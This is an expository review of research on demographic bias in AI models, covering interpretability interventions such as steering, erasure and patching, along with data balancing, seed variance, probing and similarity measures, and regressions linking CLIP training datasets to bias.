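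The more a hint changed a model's activations, the more it usually changed the films the model recommended, with a correlation of up to 0.87. To test whether the activations caused the change in recommendations, Yan and colleagues averaged the changes in activations into a direction and erased it. In Qwen3-8B, erasing the race direction at a strength of 5 from conversations that hinted at both race and age reduced the share of recommended films associated with the user's race by 12.8 percentage points. Erasing a random direction with a push of equal size changed that share by 0.1 points, so the effect depended on the direction and not just the size of the push. Across the three models in the erasure tests, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

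Erasing one attribute often failed or affected another. Yan and colleagues tried 18 combinations of model and attributes. Films associated with the targeted attribute became significantly less common in seven of them, and films associated with the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. The best result came from Mistral-7B, where erasing gender cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points and changed race-associated films by only 0.4. In the Qwen conversations about race and age, however, erasing race also cut age-associated films by about 10 points.

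It is also unclear what the erased direction represents. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model represents the user as Black, or because the films fit the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish these explanations. They also didn't train a new probe after erasure to check whether the user's group could still be read from the activations. And some of what they removed was useful, since a child who asks about playground games probably should get films for children.

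### Suppressing neurons that name a race

*Tracing the Latent Threads* studies individual neurons. It first trains a probe for race on the final activations of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It then searches the last four layers for neurons whose output vectors point in the same direction as the probe, and keeps those that raise the probability of matching words, such as "Asian" or "Chinese".

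The models predicted patients' race from sentences in real clinical notes that contained only indirect clues, such as the patient's language or country of origin. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients, so the model may have associated Russian with Asian patients.

To correct such errors, the researchers made the relevant neurons' activations strongly negative by multiplying positive values by −5 and negative values by 5. This is a much stronger intervention than setting them to zero. The table shows the results for neurons tied to explicit racial terms.

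| Model | Commonest error | Number of such errors | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient labelled Asian | 27 of 36 errors | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient labelled Black | 16 of 21 errors | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient labelled Asian | 395 of 413 errors | About 80% |

These corrections show that the reversed neurons affect which race the model names, but not that they cause the mistaken inference from a language to a race. The researchers had chosen neurons that help the model produce words such as "Asian". Reversing them makes that answer less likely, and with three options, "White" will often take its place.

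Changing neurons tied to languages and countries corrected fewer errors and left some of the original bias in place. In Llama, these neurons were more active on the notes than the ones tied to explicit terms, yet changing them had less effect, so a neuron's activity doesn't reliably show how much it influences the output. Larger changes didn't help either, and with multipliers of 20, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases. *Tracing the Latent Threads* concludes that bias is spread across many parts of a model and that changing a few neurons can't fully control it. The study tested these interventions only on guessing race, and the same neurons may have little influence on a diagnosis or a treatment.

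### Accurate information can go unused

Robbani found no relationship in Mistral-7B between how well the model encodes a group and how much it uses that information. For six pairs of attributes, such as age with political party, he measured how well the distances between groups in the activations matched the differences between those groups' answers in real surveys. He then used activation patching to copy information from one group's prompt into another's, replacing the output of all 32 attention heads in a layer at the words that stated the identity.

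Age with party matched the surveys best of the six, with a correlation of 0.63. Patching at layer 11 shifted the predictions slightly towards the other group's real answers, but the effect was not significant after correction for multiple testing ($p = 0.022$). Race with political ideology had a correlation of only 0.30, but patching had its clearest effect there ($p = 0.002$). The shift was 42% of that from replacing the whole identity in the prompt, which was also small.

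A developer who intervenes on the component where a probe works best could make predictions worse. One attention head matched the surveys fairly well for all six pairs of attributes. When Robbani patched only that head for race with religion, predictions moved, on average, away from the target group's real answers. In all 12 pairs of groups tested, the result was worse than patching a randomly chosen head. Robbani ran the patching experiments on only one model, and six pairs of attributes are too few to rule out a modest link between a probe's accuracy and the model's use of what it encodes.

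### From group to expertise to hiring

Group information might affect a decision indirectly, by changing a model's representation of someone's competence, which in turn changes the decision. Fuentes and Mueller tested the second link, from competence to decision, by steering along their "expertise" direction while three models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, with each résumé shown under four names.

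| Model | Hiring rate, steered towards novice | Not steered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering along this direction can clearly change hiring decisions, but the same task gives much weaker evidence of group differences. Fuentes and Mueller write that the signals that influence hiring differ across demographic groups, yet their appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, average scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The differences they found when users asked professional questions may be real, but the hiring experiment doesn't show that they lead to unequal decisions.

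The Llama result also shows that steering can exaggerate a direction's normal role. Without steering, the candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired, so its decisions can't have depended much on expertise as this direction measures it. Yet steering along the direction cut the hiring rate by more than half. Steering towards "collaboration" or "adaptability" raised the rate to 100%, which suggests that several favourable directions can produce a "yes".

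### Reducing stereotypes without losing knowledge

Steering along one direction doesn't reveal which parts of an activation produce the effect. Some researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "legal language" or "France".

Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders to four layers of Gemma and ranked the features by how much they differed between Black and White names. They found no recognisably racial meaning in any of the top features. They suggest that racial information may be spread over many features, or that a set of 16,000 was too small to isolate it.

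It is also possible that the features that most affect a model's answers about race don't appear to represent race. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used sparse autoencoders to test whether stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B could be reduced while leaving its knowledge of demographics intact. The model had to match names with races and genders, where some association is expected, and occupations with races and genders, where they treated any association as a stereotype. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's answers and set the most influential ones to zero. Many of these features responded to formal or technical language rather than to words for race or gender.

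For occupations, they measured how far the model's answers were from an even split:

$$D = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of answers that name group $c$ and $R(c)$ is the share in an even split. If a model names one of four races 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, $D$ is about 0.45. An even split gives 0.

Removing the features that linked names with race lowered this measure for race and occupation by 34.2%, while accuracy at matching names with races fell by 2.1%. For gender, the measure fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%. This is fairly good evidence that stereotypes about jobs can be partly separated from the ability to recognise a name.

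However, success depended heavily on how they chose the features. Another selection method increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%, so the 34.2% is a favourable result among several. That figure also combines jobs with opposite results. The model's answers became more even for engineers and sheriffs but less even for janitors and carpenters.

When the model predicted the education each occupation needs, the method that had worked for race and gender raised the error, measured against real US data, by 75.5%. The model began to answer "Bachelor's" for too many jobs. Instead choosing features that correlated with education levels reduced the error by about 31%. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that works for one attribute will be safe for another.

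### When representing race less goes with more bias

All of these methods treat group information as a possible source of bias, but a model may also need it to avoid bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the further training that makes models helpful and discourages harmful answers. They tested for bias directly, by asking the models whether they agreed with racial stereotypes, and indirectly, by asking them to pair the words "black" and "white" with others, such as "wallet" and "revolver".

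In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced agreement with stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in the word-pairing task, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

Sun and colleagues used activation patching in the smaller 8-billion-parameter model to find out why. They copied the activation for "black" or "white" from a word-pairing prompt into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then calculated

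$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race}),$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in the probability of each answer, averaged over layers. A positive score means that the copied activation favours colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 and the original model −0.022. With names that suggest a person's race, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context was clear.

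Sun and colleagues next replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white." Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, mostly when they intervened in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model to treat the two words as racial terms reduced the figure to 42.4%. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards against prejudice activate only when it represents the words as racial.

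This is strong evidence that more information about race can sometimes reduce a measured bias. But "black" and "white" are unusual because they are also colours, so pairing "black" with negative words may reflect colour symbolism rather than an association with Black people. When the prompts explicitly presented the words as colours, the larger aligned model gave almost the same answers, with 93.6% biased pairings. When the prompts used names instead, the figure was only 38.5%. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers, but meeting it doesn't show that the model makes the same association with Black people.

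The results can also be consistent with the mortgage study. Names are a clear cue to race, and with such cues the aligned Llama model did represent race and was less biased. The two studies suggest that erasing racial information could remove a safeguard as well as a risk, depending on how the model uses it.

### From possible use to actual use

Steering can show that a model is able to use group information, but it often changes activations far more than ordinary inputs would. Changing the name in a mortgage application shifts the activations by one mean-difference vector on average, plus smaller changes specific to each pair of names. In Gemma, changing the name altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, with no clear preference for either group. Steering the activations by up to forty times as much reversed almost every approval of a White applicant. Gemma can use the racial difference in its activations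 to deny loans, but it made little use of that difference under the original prompt.

Activation patching could help close this gap. Researchers could copy the activation at a single layer from the run on a Black-name application into the run on the matching White-name application. The change would be no larger than the difference that naturally occurs between the two runs, and it would show whether that layer's racial information normally affects the score. Some layers might raise the score while others lower it, leaving no difference in the final decision.

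A difference that a model encodes but does not use can still matter, because models encounter many prompts and developers often modify the models. Tripathy and Buckmann found that reworded instructions or a little fine-tuning could produce racial gaps in approvals. Models also often make unequal decisions without such changes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared ten aligned models with their original versions and found that alignment made these attributes count for more in hiring decisions.

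Interventions on a finished model also can't show where a group difference came from. The same mean-difference vector could result from stereotypes in the pretraining text, accurate statistics about the population, or later fine-tuning. Separating these causes requires comparing models that were trained differently.

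## What it takes to show that training data changed a disparity

The basic design compares two models. A researcher trains one on the original data and one on the changed data, keeps the rest of the training the same, and applies the same measure to both. If $D$ is that measure, such as the difference between a diagnosis probe's AUROC for men and for women, the estimated effect of the data is

$$\Delta = D(\text{changed data}) - D(\text{original data}).$$

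If the gap is 0.08 with the original data and 0.05 with the changed data, then $\Delta = -0.03$. Reporting both gaps as well as $\Delta$ helps, because $\Delta$ is also large when a gap of 0.05 in favour of men becomes one of 0.05 in favour of women, even though the gap is no smaller.

### What else changes along with the data

Balancing usually changes the amount of data. Deleting images of men leaves fewer images, and copying images of women makes the model train on the same ones repeatedly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues discarded about 10% of the examples when they balanced CLIP's training data. They still trained every model on a billion image-text pairs, which meant using some pairs twice for the balanced models.

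That kept the total constant, but the balanced data had about 25% fewer images in which an object detector found an adult. Models trained on it got better at classifying images and worse at matching pictures with captions. To find out why, the researchers randomly dropped examples that showed or mentioned people, without balancing anything, and saw the same pattern. Studies of disparities could use the same control, since a model that has seen fewer people may have weaker stereotypes simply because it has learned less about people.

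Quality filtering is another confound. Developers often score web documents with a classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones, which can change which topics and writers the data includes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the top-scoring 10% of documents raised a measure of stereotyping for one corpus and lowered it for another. Filtering therefore has no standard correction, and both models in a comparison need the same filter.

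Adding a new source of data changes more than the mix of groups. Suppose a developer adds X-rays from a second hospital, where most patients are Black, and the racial gap narrows. The additional Black patients may have helped, but so may the second hospital's scanners, by making the model less sensitive to differences between machines. To separate the two explanations, the developer could train a third model on X-rays from both hospitals, chosen to keep the same racial mix as the original data.

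Label rates can change too if the new patients are sicker, which can alter a classifier's errors, as in the chest X-ray studies. Joint balancing avoids this by giving each example with label $y$ and group $z$ the weight

$$\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}.$$

In a dataset of 50 men, 30 of them sick, and 50 women, 10 of them sick, the weights are 0.67 for sick men, 1.5 for healthy men, 2 for sick women and 0.75 for healthy women. Each sex then counts as 20 sick and 30 healthy patients, and the overall disease rate stays at 40%. Making all four categories the same size would also remove the link between sex and disease, but it would raise the disease rate to 50%.

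### Differences between random seeds

Two training runs on identical data still produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Disparities can vary much more between seeds than accuracy does. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), the accuracy of a toxic-text classifier stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across fine-tuning seeds, while a measure of unequal error rates between religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. The seed can also affect which stereotypes a model has. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that bias scores for professions correlated only weakly between BERT models pretrained with different seeds.

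For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They then trained classifiers on top of each frozen model to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely the classifiers' gender associations for 60 occupations correlated with US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, while accuracy hardly varied.

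Sellam and colleagues then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The correlations now ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so a researcher with one model of each kind could have concluded that swapping pronouns made the bias worse. But because each new model came from one of the original 25, they could compare it with its original. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 ($p = 0.001$). The extra training is a small confound, since it added only 2.5% to the original two million steps.

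### How many runs are enough

Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.21 percentage points, the figure that Yahia and colleagues report for a stereotype test on ten runs of a small language model. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1.71$. If the data has no effect, 95% of such differences will lie within

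$$1.96 \times 1.71 \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

of zero. Two single runs must therefore differ by about 3.4 points before the difference stands out. If the true effect is 2 points, they will differ by that much only about 22% of the time, and whenever they do in the right direction, the estimate will be at least 1.7 times too large.

More runs reduce the noise. To detect a true change $\delta$ with 80% probability, the number of runs needed with each dataset is

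$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For $\delta = 2$, this gives 5.7, so detecting a 2-point change takes six runs per dataset, or twelve in all. Detecting a 1-point change takes 23 runs per dataset.

These figures assume that scores follow a normal distribution across seeds, that $\sigma$ is the same for both datasets, that the runs are independent and that the researcher planned a single comparison. They also treat $\sigma$ as known. A researcher who estimates it from the same runs needs seven per dataset instead of six. With only ten seeds, the estimate of $\sigma$ is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, which corresponds to 3 to 20 runs per dataset. Scores for a single category of stereotype can vary far more across seeds than the total does. For physical appearance, the standard deviation was 5.91, and detecting a 2-point change would take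 about 138 runs per dataset.

Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. If paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $1-\rho$ times what it would be if they were independent, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number. Continuing from the same checkpoint, as Sellam and colleagues did, usually creates such a correlation. Training two models from scratch on different data with the same seed may not.

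The calculation also applies only to the test questions used. Sellam and colleagues address this by resampling both the models and the occupations. When they compared continued training on swapped pronouns with training from scratch on them, resampling only the models gave $p = 0.005$, but resampling the occupations as well gave $p = 0.132$. The advantage of training from scratch may therefore be specific to those 60 occupations.

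Few research groups can afford to pretrain a large model a dozen times. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) proposes a cheaper substitute for repeated runs. Repeating only the fine-tuning also costs less. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that averages over three fine-tuning seeds gave stable patterns for cognitive biases, but these averages don't capture the variation from pretraining.

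### Why activations are hard to compare between models

Researchers can directly compare two models' percentages of stereotyped answers, but not their activations, which have no common axes. One model might give men the activation $(1,0)$ and women $(-1,0)$, while another gives them $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Both encode gender equally well, but a probe that uses only the first number will fail on the second model. Researchers therefore have to fit a new probe for each model, so a difference in scores may come from the probes rather than the models.

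The usual remedy is to give both probes the same type of classifier, labelled examples, tuning effort and rule for choosing a layer. The result may still depend on these choices. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) asks whether a ranking of two models holds across different probes, and *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that accuracy is easy to game when a study ignores the probe's complexity. It is safer to repeat the comparison with several sizes of probe.

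*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. The total also reflects how hard the probe was to learn. In tests on parts of speech, it stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

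Distances between group averages also grow with the length of the activations. Dividing by the typical activation length corrects for this, as it does for steering vectors. Dividing by the spread within each group is often better, because it shows how much the groups overlap. Suppose the group averages are 2 apart in one model, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and 20 apart in another, with a standard deviation of 20. The second distance is ten times larger, but if the activations are normally distributed along the line between the averages, the AUROC for telling the groups apart is 0.92 in the first model and only 0.76 in the second.

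A better model may also encode everything more clearly, including group membership. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores rise early in pretraining, at about the same time as general language ability, so an undertrained model can look less biased. To check for this, researchers can also probe for neutral properties, such as whether a text is about cooking. If the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88 for gender and from 0.79 to 0.87 for neutral properties, the new data probably improved the model in general and had no special effect on gender.

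### Similarity measures and what they can miss

Some measures avoid the problem of axes by comparing the relations between inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) runs the same inputs through both models and subtracts the average activation from each model's results. For each model, it then makes a table of how similar every input is to every other. If $K$ and $L$ are these tables,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

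Identical patterns give 1. Rotating a model's activations or making them all ten times longer doesn't change the result.

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compares 30 language models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on six measures, one of which is CKA. The other five concern the models' answers and include accuracy, the direction of stereotyped answers, and how often fine-tuning to follow instructions turns a biased answer into "unknown". CKA needs activations, so it works only for the open models.

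Fine-tuning greatly changed the answers. Gemma 2 9B switched from a biased answer to "unknown" on 73% of the ambiguous questions about gender. But the average CKA similarity between matching layers was 0.94 to 0.99 in the five pairs of original and fine-tuned models for which Jeong and colleagues summarise it. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly leaves the models' internal representations intact and suppresses stereotypes without removing them.

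That conclusion is plausible, but CKA is weak evidence for it because large differences between inputs dominate the score. For example, a model might represent four texts by topic and by the writer's gender, as $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$. If fine-tuning sets the second number to zero, a gender probe falls from perfect accuracy to chance, yet the CKA between the representations before and after fine-tuning is 0.99995. A high CKA therefore can't establish that group information survived fine-tuning, so the comparison also needs group probes.

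Using several measures prevented some mistakes. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B turned many biased answers into "unknown", which would look like progress on its own, but the average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 11.95 to 15.71. "Unknown" had replaced more answers that went against the stereotype than answers that matched it.

Jeong and colleagues interpret only comparisons between a model and its own fine-tuned version. They treat comparisons between different companies' models as descriptive, because those models also differ in architecture and training methods. Even the stricter comparisons don't isolate the effect of data, since fine-tuning can change the training objective along with the examples.

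### How proxies bring a correlation back

A well-designed comparison may still find that balancing the data did little. One reason is that balancing how often a group appears with a label doesn't balance how often it appears with everything related to that label. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Even after balancing, a model may still associate pilots with men if machines appear with men elsewhere in the data, because cockpits look like machines.

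The following invented dataset has 400 images of each sex. Exactly 10% of each are pilots, so sex and occupation are perfectly balanced.

| | Pilot, machine visible | Other job, machine visible | Pilot, no machine | Other job, no machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 240 | 0 | 120 |
| Women | 40 | 80 | 0 | 280 |

Suppose a model's predictions depend only on whether an image contains a machine. Of the 400 images with machines, 80 show pilots, so the model gives each of the 400 a 20% probability of "pilot" and every other image 0%. Machines appear in 70% of the images of men and 30% of the images of women. The average probability of "pilot" is therefore 14% for men and 6% for women.

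In this case, a model that also recognised sex would do better. Among images with machines, it would give men a probability of 14.3% and women 33.3%, which makes the average across all images 10% in both groups. Developers can also fix the data by taking the images of men in other jobs and replacing 160 that show machines with 160 that don't.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested how such extra correlations affect activations. They trained networks to separate small handwritten digits from large ones, in images with a red or blue band whose colour usually matched the digit's size. A classifier could identify the colour from the activations with a score of 0.996, where guessing gives 0.5. Balancing colour across digit sizes lowered the score to 0.486. The researchers then added a green cross whose position was correlated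 with both colour and size, and again balanced only the colour. The score then averaged 0.665, though it varied widely between runs. Accuracy for the worst-off combination of colour and size was 56%, compared with 84% without the cross.

Photographs gave a similar result. In a network trained to detect blond hair, balancing hair colour with perceived gender lowered the score for predicting gender from the network's activations from 0.868 to 0.709. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another correlated attribute explains the remaining predictability.

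Balancing more proxies may help, but only balancing all of them is guaranteed to. If machines push a model's "pilot" score towards men and uniforms push it equally towards women, balancing only the machines would create a gap that wasn't there before. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced 42 proxies suggested by a language model, and this hindered their attempt to weaken the link between gender and occupation.

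Balancing can even create a correlation between group and features that the original data lacked. Suppose half the men and half the women applying for a job are qualified, and an employer hires every qualified person plus half of the unqualified men. The hiring rate is 75% for men and 50% for women. Joint balancing makes the rate 62.5% for both. But a third of the hired men are unqualified, while all the hired women are qualified, so 42% of men in the balanced data are qualified, compared with 62.5% of women. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever real features, such as qualifications, cause the label. The risk is lower when the label causes the features, as when a disease causes a shadow on an X-ray.

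### Conflicting targets

Balancing gets harder with more groups and labels. The algorithm that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use gives each example a weight $q$ and tries to keep two averages close to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\big].$$

$s_k$ marks membership of group $k$, $\pi_k$ is the group's target share, and $y_r$ marks label $r$. The first average is zero when group $k$ has its target share of the whole dataset, and the second is zero when it has that share of the examples with label $r$. Ten groups and 100 labels give 1,010 conditions.

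Some sets of conditions cannot all be met. Suppose a developer wants half the pilots to be women and 60% to be over 40, but every female pilot in the data is under 40. If half the pilots are women, at most half can be over 40, whatever the weights. The algorithm therefore penalizes violations of its conditions but allows some. Each added condition can make it harder to meet the ones the developer cares about most. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues explain their disappointing result with proxies this way.

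### Errors in group labels

Many image collections don't record people's gender or race, so researchers often use a classifier to guess them, as *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) points out. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues inferred gender from both the image and the caption. The image classifier labeled one picture of a sleeping doctor "woman", but the caption contained the words "male doctor".

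Random errors make a gap look smaller. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the rates of some outcome in two groups. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the people labelled as group 1 really belong to group 0, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled as group 0 belong to group 1. The measured gap is

$$\big[(1-\alpha)r_1+\alpha r_0\big]-\big[\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_0\big]=(1-\alpha-\beta)(r_1-r_0).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) use this result to set stricter targets for noisy labels. If a developer will tolerate a true gap of 10 points, the measured gap must not exceed 7. If the measured gap is zero, the true gap is also zero.

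This holds only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, and a classifier that guesses gender from a photograph may well use the person's clothes or surroundings. Suppose that a balanced dataset has 400 people labelled as men and 400 labelled as women, with 40 pilots in each group, and that the only errors are 20 female pilots whom the classifier labelled as men because of their uniforms. Then 20 of the 380 men are pilots (5%), and so are 60 of the 420 women (14%). The measured association is zero, but the developer has trained the model on data in which women are more likely than men to be pilots.

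## Comparing existing models and their training data

Because repeated pretraining is expensive, many researchers instead compare existing models, or count what a public training set contains and check whether a model trained on it has matching associations. These studies can cover far more models than training experiments, but the models usually differ in much more than their data.

### The 2022 claim about uncurated images

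An early comparison seemed to show that unfiltered data makes image models fairer. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) compared their SEER models, trained on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram photos, with models trained on ImageNet, whose photos mostly show objects. For each of several thousand faces, they found the face with the most similar embedding in a second collection and checked whether the two people had the same gender.

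| Training data | Women matched correctly | Men matched correctly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 62.1% | 93.0% | 31 |
| Instagram, without labels | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9 |
| Instagram, without labels, much larger model | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2 |

The two models with gaps of 31 and 9 points had the same architecture and training method, so the data probably explains most of that difference. But the Instagram collection was about 800 times larger and contained far more pictures of people, especially women. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap, with or without curation. The gap also narrowed because SEER encoded women's gender more accurately, which researchers who treat encoding as a fault would consider worse.

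The results for household objects were less impressive. On Dollar Street, a set of photos from homes in 54 countries, the largest SEER model improved accuracy by 24% for the poorest homes and 11% for the richest, but the gap between them fell only from 29.6 to 26.9 percentage points.

Later work found that curated data could do at least as well. *DINOv2* (2023) introduced a model trained on 142 million curated images, with a gap of 23.1 points between rich and poor homes. It was still much less accurate at recognising objects in Africa (74.0%) than in Europe (89.7%). (The paper's text puts this drop at 25.7%, which doesn't match those scores.) The result shows that a model can match SEER without uncurated data, but it doesn't show that curation helps, because DINOv2 also had a different architecture and training method.

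More data doesn't reliably close the gap either. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that going from 1 billion to 100 billion distinct examples changed the income gap by less than a point in its two larger models. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found that adding languages didn't shrink gender and race skews in the released CLIP models it examined.

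### A regression on 131 CLIP models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They gave 26 association tests to each of 131 CLIP models, which covered 55 architectures and were trained on 26 datasets. The tests compared how close two groups lie to pleasant and unpleasant things, using the effect size $d$ from the word-embedding test. The pairs of groups were flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, White and Black people, women and men, and young and old people. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same embedding space, the tests could also mix the two, for example by comparing photos of people with pleasant words.

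This gave $131 \times 26 = 3{,}406$ scores, of which 79% were positive, meaning they matched the direction of the human association. The average score was 1.34 for flowers and 1.49 for instruments, but only 0.25 for race, 0.36 for gender and 0.01 for age. In the age tests, models tended to place young people closer to pleasantness in text and old people closer to it in images.

To find out which features of a model go with higher scores, they fitted a regression of roughly this form:

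$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{model size}) + \beta_{\text{architecture}} + \beta_{\text{dataset}} + \beta_2 \log(\text{dataset size}) + u_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon.$$

The term $u_{\text{test}}$ makes this a mixed-effects regression. It gives each of the 20 combinations of test topic and input type its own baseline and its own response to model and dataset size. Without it, the regression would treat the large difference between the flowers and age topics as unexplained noise. The term $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise.

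Each dataset coefficient is the predicted difference in $d$ between a model trained on that dataset and an otherwise similar model trained on CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned images. If a CC12M model has a $d$ of 0.20 on some test, the regression predicts 0.81 for an otherwise similar model trained on DFN.

| Dataset family | How its creators chose the examples | Coefficient | 95% interval |
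|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | A neural network picked the best pairs from CommonPool | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | Web pairs, with duplicates and explicit images removed | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| DataComp | A further filtered part of CommonPool | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's private dataset | Captions containing words from a list, with a cap per word | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | Pairs whose image and caption match according to CLIP | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
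| MetaCLIP | Web pairs balanced across a list of concepts | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

Architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect at the study's cut-off of $p < 0.01$. The coefficient for model size was close to zero ($p = 0.589$). Larger datasets were associated with slightly higher scores ($p = 0.037$), a result that would have been significant at the more common cut-off of 0.05.

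*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) also suggests that dataset size can matter. When the training data grew from LAION's 400 million image-text pairs to 2 billion, the average score a CLIP model gave the label "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for photos of Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for photos of Black women. A follow-up on 14 models found that the same growth raised this kind of error in some large models and lowered it in some small ones, so an average over many models could hide these effects.

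### Does quality filtering increase bias?

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data to improve accuracy tends to increase bias, and that filtering by neural network increases it most. DFN's high coefficient fits this conclusion, but those of LAION and DataComp fit it less well. LAION's creators also used a neural network, CLIP, to discard poorly matched pairs, yet LAION has one of the lower coefficients. DataComp is a filtered version of CommonPool, but its coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's.

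The most useful comparison is between DFN and CommonPool, because DFN's examples came from CommonPool. The intervals for their coefficients overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the coefficients differ, since both depend on the same CC12M baseline. A direct test of the difference would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

The regression also can't identify which property of a dataset matters. It has one coefficient for each dataset family, which reflects everything that distinguishes the family, including its sources, languages, caption style and share of images with people. The researchers tried to give each dataset its own coefficient, but the calculation failed to converge. The LAION family therefore combines datasets of 80 million to 5 billion image-text pairs, one of them selected for attractive images.

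CC12M is also an awkward baseline because its creators replaced people's names in the captions with a generic marker, while 8 of the 26 tests use names to represent groups. A model trained on few captions containing "Jamal" may show little association simply because it has learned little about the name. A low baseline raises every other dataset's coefficient, but it can't explain differences among those datasets. A later count found nearly the same mix of perceived gender and race in CC12M as in LAION-400M, so the mix of people probably doesn't explain a low baseline.

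Eight of the 26 tests involve only flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and models with stronger associations on these eight tend to be more accurate. If a dataset raised those eight scores by 0.6 and left the tests about people unchanged, its coefficient would still rise by about 0.18. Part of DFN's coefficient could therefore reflect better embeddings. A separate regression on the tests about people would be a better guide to social bias.

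The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The regression treats the 26 scores from one model as independent observations, although a quirk of that model could affect many of them. The 3,406 scores also make the evidence about datasets look stronger than it is, because they come from 26 datasets in ten families.

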